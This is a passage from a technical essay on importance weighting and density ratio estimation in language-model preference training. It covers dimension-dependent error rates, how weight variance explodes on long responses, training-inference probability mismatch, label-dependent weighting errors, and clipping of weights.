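Halving the error at that rate takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples, which is 16 times as many for d = 2 and about 4.5 quadrillion (2^52) times as many for d = 50.

The exponent leaves out constants, which also grow with dimension. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* quotes a more refined bound, in which the sample size needed for an error of ε is on the order of d^d / ε^(d+2). With ε = 0.1, that is about 40,000 samples in two dimensions and 10²² in ten.

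The table gives the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the root-mean-square error of the ratio, ignoring logarithmic terms. These factors are for the worst case in each class, and extra structure can change them completely.

| What is known about the ratio or the data | d = 2 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio, nothing more | 16 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Lipschitz ratio, data near a two-dimensional surface | 16 | 16 |
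| Ratio with 25 bounded derivatives | 4.2 | 16 |
| Correct parametric model of the ratio | 4 | 4 |

The usual explanation for why neural networks do better than the worst case is that data lie near a low-dimensional surface. How much this improves the bound depends on the method of proof. *Generative Learning With Euler Particle Transport* (2020) gives a bound that replaces the dimension m with M·ln m, where M is the dimension of the surface. For an embedding with 4,096 coordinates and a five-dimensional surface, this reduces 4,096 to about 42, which is still large.

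A second kind of structure limits which coordinates depend directly on one another. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) proves a rate of N^(−1/(2+r)), where r is the size of the largest group of coordinates that are all directly linked. If each item in a sequence depended only on the one before it, r would be 2 at any length. A transformer lets every token depend on all the earlier ones, so nothing guarantees a small r for text. The estimator in *CINDES* (2025), which also trains a classifier, adapts to such structure without anyone specifying it. Both results apply to continuous densities, and extending them to ratios between language models would take further work.

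Only the ratio has to be simple, not the two densities, which is more hopeful for preference optimization. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) reaches the minimax rate assuming only that the ratio is smooth, in a class so broad that no method could reliably estimate the densities themselves. A fine-tuned model and the model it started from are both complicated distributions, but if fine-tuning mostly made the answers shorter and more polite, their ratio could be fairly simple.

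Other recent bounds relax or add conditions without removing the dependence on dimension:

- Liu and Guo obtain N^(−2α/(2α+d)) for their boosted trees, where α plays the role of β, and where the error is the excess of their loss over its minimum. Their guarantee requires very large ratios to be exponentially rare. A ratio whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, which is roughly what long responses produce, has tails too heavy for this condition.
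- Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study the ratio of a joint density to the product of its marginals. They prove faster rates when the pairs come from data augmentation. Their densities must stay above a fixed positive constant everywhere, which rules out gaps in coverage.
- Kitazawa's upper and lower bounds both shrink like N^(−1/d), for estimators that satisfy a Lipschitz condition. An upper bound of that form is slightly better than the minimax rate for Lipschitz ratios. It comes from a reformulated loss that stands in for early stopping, so it is weaker evidence than the lower bound about what ordinary training achieves.

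Smoothness has no obvious meaning for strings, so for text these theorems can only describe the ratio between embeddings.

### Exact weights on long responses

Suppose now that estimation is perfect. The weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, w = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T. Each token ratio averages 1 under the data policy, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_Q[r²] − 1. If the token ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

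E_Q[w²] = E_Q[r₁²] · E_Q[r₂²] · … · E_Q[r_T²] = (1 + χ²)^T

Chen and colleagues state this identity for independent tokens, but tokens in real text are not independent. The second moment is still at least (1 + a)^T if χ² is at least a after every prefix. Averaging over the tokens from last to first, with the earlier ones held fixed each time, contributes a factor of 1 + χ² for each prefix, and each factor is at least 1 + a.

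A per-token χ² divergence of 0.01 is small and corresponds to token ratios that typically fall between 0.9 and 1.1. Over 500 tokens, however, the second moment of the response's ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145, so 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 69. A preference pair contains two such responses, drawn independently for the same prompt, so the second moment of its weight is 145² ≈ 21,000, and 100,000 pairs would have an effective sample size of about five.

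| χ² per token | Item | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Response | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.001 | Pair | 82% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | Response | 37% | 0.7% | below 0.001% |
| 0.01 | Pair | 14% | 0.005% | below 0.001% |

The table shows the effective share of the sample, which is one divided by the second moment of the weights. The weights also become very uneven. If the log-weight of a 500-token response is roughly normal, a second moment of 145 implies a median weight of about 0.08, even though the average is still 1. A few rare responses with very large weights account for most of that average. A dataset that happens to contain none of them gives an average well below 1, and nothing in the data indicates that they are missing.

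*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao et al., 2025) measured these log-weights on 217,454 responses from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The ratio compared the model in training with the slightly older copy that had generated the responses. The standard deviation of the log-weight was about 0.0304 times the square root of the response's length in tokens, and the distribution was close to normal with slightly heavier tails. If it were exactly normal, the effective share would be 63% at 500 tokens and about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Preference datasets often come from models that differ from the current policy much more than that older copy did.

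Heavy tails can make the effective share fall sooner than a normal approximation predicts. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on responses that the initial model generated throughout training. The effective share fell below one half at the 11th training step, three steps earlier than a normal distribution with the same average would have implied. This share was for weights on single tokens, so the share for weights on whole responses would have fallen even faster.

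### Errors in the token probabilities

When a fine-tuned model replaces the unknown policy that generated the data, its per-token errors add up in the log-weight. A constant bias of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 2.5 nats over 500 tokens, which gives the response e^2.5 ≈ 12 times its proper weight. A pair of such responses gets about 150 times its proper weight.

A constant per-token bias distorts the relative weights of responses with different lengths. A bias of 0.005 multiplies the weight of a 100-token response by 1.6 and that of a 500-token response by 12, so the longer response gains a factor of 7 over the shorter one from the bias alone. A negative bias of the same size would favor the shorter response by the same factor. If every response had the same length, the bias would multiply all the weights equally, and dividing by their average would remove it.

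Errors that average to zero in the log-ratio still inflate the average weight. Suppose each token's log-ratio is too high or too low by 0.1, with equal probability. The two cases multiply the weight by 1.105 and 0.905, which average to 1.005. Over 500 independent tokens, the average weight grows by a factor of 1.005⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 12, the same as with the constant bias. Unlike the constant bias, this noise differs between responses of the same length, so dividing by the average weight can't remove it. It also cuts the effective sample size by a factor of more than 100.

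Independent errors partly cancel when summed, so their total grows with the square root of the text's length, but errors that share a cause do not cancel. For example, a stand-in model that assigns slightly too low a probability to one author's style will do so in every sentence by that author.

Guarantees for training also weaken with length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how large the gap between the objective a trainer optimizes and the true objective can get when the responses come from a slightly different model. Classical bounds on this gap grow with the square of the length T, so doubling the length quadruples them. The paper derives bounds that grow with T^(3/2) and with T. All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any single token, so a large divergence at one token can make the guarantee useless for the whole response.

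### Extrapolation where there are no data

A fitted ratio model returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike any of its training samples. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing constrains the model on such inputs. The least-squares loss is still well defined and training finishes normally, but the output for these inputs is an extrapolation that depends on the model's form.

In Kitazawa's minimal example, one set of samples lies at the points 1 to R and the other at points from R + 1 onwards, so no point appears in both. The overfitting described earlier then continues for as long as training does, and the KL loss falls without limit. Practitioners usually stop training when the held-out loss stops improving, which gives finite ratios, but their size depends partly on when training stopped.

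Two models hardly ever write the same 500-token answer, so almost every long response appears in only one of the two models' samples, and the ratio estimate has to rely on similarities between different responses. For example, suppose a classifier is fitted on responses of 100 to 300 tokens, where the log-ratio rises by 0.01 per token, but the true log-ratio levels off beyond 300 tokens. If the classifier extends the linear trend to 2,000 tokens, it overestimates the log-ratio by 17 nats, which makes the estimated ratio about 24 million times too large.

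How much errors in the ratio matter depends on where the ratio is used. Importance weights are only needed for responses in the dataset. If the data policy never generates a response C, the classifier may assign C an arbitrarily large ratio, but that ratio is never used as a weight. The harm comes from C's absence and from inflated weights on dataset responses that resemble C. A method that learns the ratio as its policy is more vulnerable to these errors, because the trained model generates responses that were in neither set of samples.

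Capping the weights makes the estimates more stable but does not remove the systematic error caused by missing support. Chen and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of treating thin coverage as no coverage, which discards data that could have narrowed the estimate.

### When two programs disagree about the same model

When both models are on disk, their ratio can be computed without estimation, but the result can still be wrong. Developers usually generate responses with an inference engine such as vLLM and train with another program, such as FSDP. The two programs perform the same calculation on the same weights, but in a different order and with different low-level code. Computer arithmetic rounds after each step, so a different order can give a different sum. Rounding is coarse in BF16, the most common number format in training, where the next number above 1 is about 1.008.

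In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated answers to competition mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then recomputed the answers' probabilities in the training software. The weights were identical, so every ratio between the two sets of probabilities should have been exactly 1. In BF16, the log-ratios of whole responses spread further from zero as the responses got longer. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses three more of them for precision, and the mismatch was about 24 times smaller. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes how rewriting the low-level code removed the gap entirely for an 8-billion-parameter model, by making the generation and training software produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

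The software that generates a response and the software used in training usually assign nearly the same probability to each token, but occasionally they differ widely. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, reports typical differences of about 0.001. In the same responses, a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation software and 0.01 in the training software, which changes the ratio for the whole response by a factor of 40. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes an answer that began "The problem states". The generation software's top choice for the next token was "that", while the training software gave a 56% chance to a colon and a line break.

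Models built as a mixture of experts, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, have an additional source of error. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far the odds of each sampled token differed between the two programs. Write p for the training software's probability and m for its odds divided by the generation software's odds. The token's ratio is then

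k = p + (1 − p)·m

If m = 2, a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.01, and one with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 1.9. Most of the error therefore comes from uncertain tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, the average of m was about 7, but the average of m² was 9.2 million. Weighting each token by its exact ratio would remove the bias in the token probabilities, but Yu and colleagues calculated that it would raise their bound on the gradient's error to more than twenty times its value for uncorrected noise.

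Rounding errors of this size can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares two runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether generation matched the training software exactly. In the mismatched run, the score on held-out problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while the matched run reached 0.534.

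A large total error doesn't always do harm. Li and colleagues generated responses with the model stored in 8-bit numbers, which produced errors of about 0.02 nats per token and 8.9 nats over long responses. A weight for the whole response would have been off by a factor of more than 7,000. But their training method corrected each token separately, and the remaining bias was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient. With 16-bit generation, the error was below 0.001 nats per token.

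Those experiments all used reinforcement learning with freshly generated responses. Standard DPO is less exposed to mismatches between training and generation software, because the same training software can compute both probabilities in its ratio. The risk is greater for an importance weight, whose denominator should be the probability with which the generation software produced the response. Li and colleagues list two other ways this denominator can be wrong. Converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens, and decoding settings can make the recorded probabilities differ from those used for sampling.

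Decoding settings can have a large effect on ratio estimates. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the tokens it keeps hold 99% of the probability on average, the model's unadjusted log-probabilities are too low by about 0.01 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, a weight that divides by the unadjusted probabilities is about 150 times too large, even if the developer has the right model and computes its probabilities without rounding error.

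## How errors in the weights move the learned model

If every importance weight in the dataset is too large by the same factor, even 150, the loss is multiplied by a constant and its minimum stays in the same place. Errors do harm when they differ between examples. How far they move the trained model depends on what the model can represent and on whether the weights depend on the labels.

### From the weights to the parameters

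Let θ be the parameters of the model in training, ℓ(θ) its loss on one preference pair, w the true weight of the pair and ŵ the estimate. Training with the estimate minimizes E[ŵ ℓ(θ)], where the average runs over the data distribution. The difference from the intended objective is

E[ŵ ℓ(θ)] − E[w ℓ(θ)] = E[ (ŵ − w) ℓ(θ) ]

This is the plug-in error in the objective. Its size alone says little about the trained model, because adding the same amount at every θ would leave the minimum in place. To find how far the minimum moves, write θ_w and θ_ŵ for the parameters that minimize the two objectives. The average gradient is zero at a minimum, so E[w ∇ℓ(θ_w)] = 0 and E[ŵ ∇ℓ(θ_ŵ)] = 0. Expanding the second equation around θ_w gives

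0 ≈ E[ŵ ∇ℓ(θ_w)] + E[ŵ ∇²ℓ(θ_w)] · (θ_ŵ − θ_w)

We can subtract E[w ∇ℓ(θ_w)] from the first term, since it is zero. In the second term we can replace ŵ with w, which only changes the result by a product of two small errors. Solving for the shift gives

θ_ŵ − θ_w ≈ −H⁻¹ · E[ (ŵ − w) ∇ℓ(θ_w) ], where H = E[w ∇²ℓ(θ_w)]

H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, H⁻¹ is large and a small error in the weights moves the parameters a long way. The resulting increase in the true loss is about half the curvature times the square of the parameter shift, so halving the errors in the weights cuts the increase to about a quarter.

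The formula also shows which errors cancel. If each weight is off by a random percentage unrelated to the pair, the average on the right-hand side is zero, so the errors add noise but don't shift the model systematically. An error that grows with response length doesn't cancel this way, and it shifts the parameters if the model's remaining mistakes on long responses tend to go in one direction.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) gives an explicit upper bound on how far errors in the weights can shift the coefficients in weighted least squares. The bound grows in proportion to the error when the error is small, and goes to infinity as the error becomes large enough to cancel the curvature of the loss.

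### Whether the model can match the truth

Suppose a reward model for the running example has one parameter, t, and gives A, B and C the rewards 0, t and 2t. The derivative of the loss with respect to a predicted reward gap is the predicted probability minus the true one. The best t therefore satisfies

f_AB · (σ(t) − p_AB) + 2 f_AC · (σ(2t) − p_AC) + f_BC · (σ(t) − p_BC) = 0

Here f is a pair's frequency in the data multiplied by its weight, and p is the true probability that the later letter wins. The factor of 2 appears because the gap between A and C grows twice as fast as t.

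If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, setting t = 1 makes all three brackets zero. The weights multiply zeros, so they have no effect on the answer. If the true rewards are instead 0, 2 and 1, B is the best response, and no value of t fits all three pairs because the model always places B halfway between A and C. The AB pairs fit best at t = 2, the AC pairs at t = 0.5 and the BC pairs at t = −1, and the weights determine the compromise.

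| Weights | AB, AC, BC | t if true rewards are 0, 1, 2 | t if true rewards are 0, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Correct | 0.4, 1, 2.5 | 1 | 0.23 |
| From a classifier that confuses B and C | 0.64, 0.64, 2.56 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correct except that A's ratio is doubled | 0.8, 2, 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 |

The correct weights improve the model on the pairs that the current policy generates, which is where it will be used (last column). On these pairs, the unweighted fit has an average loss of 0.72, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. The correctly weighted fit has a loss of 0.68. It still ranks C above B, as any positive t does, but with less confidence.

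The classifier's weights for AB and AC are badly off, but t hardly moves because one error pushes it up and the other pushes it down. Doubling A's ratio moves t much more. It doubles the weight of both pairs that contain A, and both pairs push t up, so their errors add together. The first-order formula gives 0.24 for the classifier's weights, which is nearly right, and 0.52 for the doubled ratio, which is too high because a doubling is not a small error.

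*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, for large samples, the best weight is the density ratio if the model is misspecified and the same for every example if the model is correct. For moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

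Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for the case of a correct model. For any one input, the expected log loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the predicted ones, which is never negative and is zero at the true parameters. The true parameters therefore still minimize the sum when each input's loss is multiplied by a positive weight. With preference data, the input is a prompt and an unordered pair of responses, so any positive weight that depends only on these is harmless in the limit of unlimited data, however wrong it is as a density ratio.

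With limited data, weights still add variance. In the example with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, the correct weights raise the variance of the fitted t by about 45%, so 1,000 weighted pairs determine t about as precisely as 690 unweighted ones.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that no method beats unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor when a parametric model is correct. The excess loss of unweighted fitting on the target distribution is on the order of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices under the source and target distributions, which measure how much information one example provides about the parameters. The result requires a smooth loss with a single minimum but puts no limit on the density ratio. For misspecified models, they proved that weighted fitting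 is optimal in certain worst cases, provided the ratio is bounded.

Researchers disagree about whether reward models are misspecified, meaning that no choice of parameters reproduces the true preferences. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct. Ackermann and colleagues assume that their reward model cannot represent the true human reward. They interpret overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, as the result of this limitation. A larger network can still be misspecified, because real preferences may violate the Bradley–Terry model. Even when each annotator's preferences follow that model, the pooled preferences of annotators with different tastes generally don't. Reward models are therefore probably misspecified to some degree, and DPO has a similar problem when its policy class is too limited.

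### Weights that depend on which response won

The protection that a correct model gives disappears if a pair's weight depends on its label. Let q be the true probability that y₁ beats y₂. Suppose the pair gets weight w₁ when y₁ wins and w₂ when y₂ wins. After weighting, y₁ wins a share w₁q / (w₁q + w₂(1 − q)) of the comparisons. The log odds of that share are

log( q/(1 − q) ) + log( w₁/w₂ ) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + log( w₁/w₂ )

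A flexible reward model fits the weighted labels correctly, so every reward gap it learns between responses B and A is off by log(w₁/w₂), where w₁ is the weight when B beats A and w₂ is the weight when A beats B. More data or a larger model won't remove this error. If w₁ is twice w₂, the model learns a gap of 1.69 instead of 1 and predicts that B wins 84% of the time instead of 73%.

One way to make this mistake is to weight each pair by the density ratio of the preferred response alone. In the running example, the ratios 0.4, 1 and 2.5 would turn the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −0.92, 1 and 2.92. In general, this adds the log density ratio log(π/μ) to every reward, which raises the rewards of responses that are more likely under the current policy π than under μ. The distorted preferences still follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so checking how well the reward model fits its weighted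 training data would not reveal the error.

Exact probabilities can also lead to this error, as in the Olmo 3 data, where a large model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. If each response's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, then w₁/w₂ is exactly the inverse of the odds, worked out earlier, that y₁ is chosen rather than y₂. The weights cancel the odds, so each response in a pair wins half the time and the learned reward is the same for every response. This happens because the source of a response determines its label, and the weights remove all information about the source.

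A milder version can occur in ordinary data if a developer fits one stand-in model to the preferred responses and another to the rejected ones, then divides each response by its own stand-in. In the running example, even perfect stand-ins would shrink the learned rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to about 0, 0.12 and 0.25. Using one stand-in for both responses avoids the problem. If a classifier always reads the preferred response first, averaging its weights over both orders removes the dependence on the label.

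A weight should depend on the label when the aim is to imitate annotators other than those who labelled the data. In that case log(w₁/w₂) is the intended change in the reward gap, so any error in the ratio directly changes the learned gap. Overestimating w₁/w₂ by 20% adds log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 to the gap.

### What the learning bounds guarantee

The first-order formula applies when errors are small and data is unlimited. Learning bounds cover finite datasets but require stronger assumptions about the learning algorithm or the weights.

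*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) studies the effect of using estimated weights. A learner has a large pool of n unlabelled points but gets labels for only a biased selection of them. The correct weight for a point is one divided by its probability of being selected. The paper calls an algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights can cause only a small change in the loss at any point. It proves that kernel methods with a squared-norm penalty, such as kernel ridge regression, have this property, and that the possible change in loss is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty, λ.

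When selection probabilities are estimated by counting how often each point was selected, the resulting bound on the difference in loss between the models trained with true and estimated weights is

(a²κ²/2λ) · B² · √( (log 2m′ + log(1/δ)) / (p₀ n) )

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *a* limits how fast the cost changes with the prediction, κ² limits the size of the kernel, B is the largest true or estimated weight, m′ is the number of distinct training points, and p₀ is the probability of the rarest point. That point appears roughly p₀n times in the pool. Quadrupling this count halves the bound, and doubling B quadruples the bound. A long response usually appears only once, so counting doesn't work for text unless similar responses are first clustered.

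Cortes and colleagues also tested weights on nine regression datasets. For each dataset, they tried ten random selection biases and kept the one for which ideal weights helped most, so the tests favored weighting. Compared with no weighting, ideal weights and weights estimated from clusters both reduced the error on all nine datasets, but kernel mean matching increased it on four. On a dataset of California house prices, the normalized error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with ideal weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. Kernel mean matching is difficult to tune, which may explain part of its poor performance, but the result shows that using estimated weights can be worse than leaving the bias uncorrected.

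Even exact weights limit what a finite sample can guarantee. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, assumed known weights and a loss between 0 and 1. For one fixed model h, m examples and weights no larger than M, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

true loss ≤ weighted average loss + 2M log(1/δ)/(3m) + √( 2 d₂ log(1/δ)/m )

where d₂ is the second moment of the weights. For 100,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.013 in the running example, where the pair weights have a second moment of 2.7. For the pairs of 500-token responses in the previous section, with a second moment of about 21,000, it is 1.1. The loss can never exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. A lower bound in the same paper also grows with the second moment, so a better proof could not remove this dependence in general.

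Few weights in practice have a fixed maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, gives the example of two Gaussians with the same spread and means 0.05 apart, which are almost indistinguishable but have an unbounded density ratio. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri therefore proved a second bound that only requires the weights to have a finite second moment. Its error shrinks with the sample size m like m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2).

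For two Gaussians, the second moment of the weights is finite only if the training distribution's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a classification test with mixtures of Gaussians, learning succeeded when the ratio of standard deviations was 0.75. When it was 0.3, the error was still near 50% with 5,000 examples.

The bound also covers weights u that differ from the true ratio w, but it then gains the term |E[(w − u) ℓ]|, which is the plug-in error in the objective derived above. It requires u to be fixed before the training sample is drawn, so it doesn't directly cover weights estimated from that sample.

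Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study ratios that are both estimated and unbounded. Their method estimates the relative density ratio, limits its size, converts it to an ordinary ratio and uses the result as weights in kernel regression. With n labelled examples, the regression needs on the order of n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled samples from each distribution to learn almost as fast as it would with the true ratio. Here ι is at least ½ and is larger when the relative ratio is smoother. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would need about a million unlabelled samples from each distribution when ι = ½, and about 32,000 when ι = 1.

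This is only partly encouraging for preference data. A developer can easily generate a million unlabeled responses from the current policy, but getting a million from an unknown data policy is harder, since the dataset may be the only source. If the developer could run that policy, there would often be no need to estimate its probabilities. The theorem also assumes that all moments of the ratio are finite and that the regression model can represent the true function. Liu and colleagues leave open the misspecified case, where weights matter most for a reward model.

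Their result is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that weights are unnecessary for correctly specified models, because that finding applies to parametric models. In kernel regression, the penalty pulls the fit away from the truth at any finite sample size, so the model behaves as if it were slightly misspecified. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal in this setting.

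All these methods use the estimated ratio directly in the loss. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses a correction that uses a second fitted model to cancel the leading error.

### Why weights can fade during training

The first-order formula assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite parameters. The loss has no such minimum for a large network that can fit every training label. Once the network ranks every pair correctly, increasing the reward gaps always reduces the logistic loss further, for any positive weights.

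For a large gap g, the loss is about e^(−g), and a weight w changes it to

w · e^(−g) = e^(−(g − log w))

A weight of w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the gap, so a weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing the gap by 5.5. This matters a lot when typical gaps are around 2, but very little when they have grown to 100. Theorists have proved that in simple linear networks, the decision boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

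Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same happens in practical networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the classifier labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. The paper compared 17 differently weighted models, each a majority vote over nine training runs. On average, 82% of them agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weights but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time.

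Clear photographs of cats and dogs have a single correct label, so a sufficiently expressive model should ignore the weights anyway. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels at random. Weights that depend on the label should then shift the predictions, as in the formula for preference pairs above, but the weights still had little effect because the network memorized the flipped labels.

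An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the effect of reweighting, as did batch normalization in a residual network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The L2 result is a problem for anyone using density ratios, because how much a correct weight affects the model then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the ratios. Removing examples from one class changed the predictions even when reweighting did not.

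*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) offered a formal explanation of why the effect of importance weights fades during training, based on margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on toy data and images, again found a strong effect early in training that later disappeared.

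Preference datasets are vulnerable to this because annotators usually label each pair of long responses only once, so a large reward model can fit all the labels, including the mistaken ones. It can't do so in the three-response example because the same pair appears many times with conflicting labels, so the weights keep their effect however long training lasts.

Preference training usually stops after a few passes over the data, well before the weights lose their influence. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to fade, while fine-tuning usually takes three or four. Errors in the weights therefore usually affect the trained model. Their effect fades only in long runs, which also weaken the benefit of correct weights.

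### When estimated weights beat the true ones

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder proved in 2003 that replacing a known ratio with an estimate can reduce variance. They studied the average effect of a treatment, where each person's weight depends on their chance of receiving it. Weights based on a flexible estimate of that chance gave the lowest possible variance in large samples, while weights based on the true chance generally did not.

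In the running example, suppose 100 responses from the data policy include 40 of A, 36 of B and 24 of C, instead of the expected 50, 30 and 20. The true weights of 0.4, 1 and 2.5 give an average reward of 0.36 × 1 × 1 + 0.24 × 2.5 × 2 = 1.56, but the correct value is 1.3. If we instead estimate the data policy from the same sample as 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, the weights become 0.5, 0.83 and 2.08, and the weighted average is exactly 1.3. The sample contains too many Cs, but the estimated weight for C is too low by the same factor, so the two errors cancel.

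Using the observed pair frequencies as the denominators of the weights can also make a fitted reward model more precise. For the misspecified model with true rewards 0, 2 and 1, it reduces the large-sample variance of t by about 20%. The remaining variance comes from noise in the labels, which the weights can't remove. The correction doesn't improve precision when the model is correct, because the average gradient is then zero for each type of pair, so having too many pairs of one type doesn't move the fit.

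Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found this advantage in reinforcement learning. They used data from one policy, the behavior policy, to estimate how well another would perform. Estimating the behavior policy from the same data often gave a lower mean squared error than using the true one. It also often beat estimating it from a separate dataset, as the example would suggest, since a separate sample has its own random imbalances and an estimate from it can't compensate for those in the first.

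Their estimates sometimes improved further when the fitted behavior policy could depend on earlier steps, even though the true policy did not. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025) explained this result in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. Conditioning on a longer history lowers the variance in large samples, because the extra flexibility lets the weights correct more of the random imbalances, but it increases the bias in small samples.

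A language model fitted to a preference dataset conditions on every earlier token, so it is an extreme case of a history-dependent estimate. The model has billions of parameters, and the dataset typically contains each response only once. If the model memorized the data completely, it would give every observed response to a prompt the same probability. The estimated ratio would then be proportional to the current policy's probability, with no correction for the data policy, as in *WPO*.

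The advantage therefore depends on an estimate that is flexible enough to capture the imbalances in the sample but too simple to memorize individual responses. The fitted family must also contain, or nearly contain, the true data policy, because reducing the variance doesn't remove the bias from consistent per-token errors. Fitting the stand-in on one half of the data and scoring the other half prevents memorization but loses the correction for random imbalances. This is usually worthwhile for long responses, because the stand-in would otherwise memorize much of what it is supposed to correct.

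## Clipping, flattening and checking the weights

Even exact importance weights are often too uneven to use on long responses, so developers usually cap or compress them before training. This reduces the noise, but it also changes which distribution the weighted data represent. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, give a simple way to find that distribution. If training replaces each weight w = π/μ with some function φ(w), then for any quantity f

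E_μ[ φ(w) f ] = Z · E_Q[f], where Q(y) = μ(y) φ(w(y)) / Z and Z = E_μ[ φ(w) ]

The constant Z doesn't change where a loss has its minimum, so training with the altered weights amounts to training on data from Q. Q is the current policy π if φ(w) = w, and the data policy μ if every weight is 1. The bias is the difference between the average of f under Q and its average under π, and more data doesn't reduce it.

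### Clipping

Clipping caps each weight w at c, replacing it with min(w, c). The weighted data then represent a distribution proportional to min(π, cμ), which equals π except for responses that the current policy π is more than c times as likely to write as the data policy μ. In the running example, a cap of 1.5 changes the weights from 0.4, 1 and 2.5 to 0.4, 1 and 1.5. The weighted data contain A, B and C in shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, compared with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the current policy.

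The cap also limits the variance. Since min(w, c)² is never more than c·w, and w averages 1, the second moment of the clipped weights is at most c.

On long text, a cap can affect few examples and still change most of the target. The exact weights of the 500-token responses from earlier had a second moment of 145. If their log-weights are normally distributed, a cap of 1.5 raises the effective share of the sample from 0.7% to about 31%. It lowers the weights of only about 10% of the dataset's responses, but responses of that kind make up about 82% of what the current policy writes.

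Capping the weight of a preference pair can give a different result from capping each response's ratio before multiplying. The pair of A and C has a weight of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which a cap of 1.5 leaves unchanged. Capping each ratio first gives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) caps the product and uses it to weight DPO and a related loss. The printed formula has "max", but the cap described in the text needs "min". As printed, the formula would set a minimum weight and leave large weights unlimited.

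In proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the reinforcement learning methods descended from it, "clipping" means something harsher. A response or token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio has moved past a limit in the direction that training was pushing it. If C dropped out of the example, the weighted data would contain only A and B, in shares of 0.4 and 0.6. The average reward would then be 0.6, below the 0.7 of the unweighted data.

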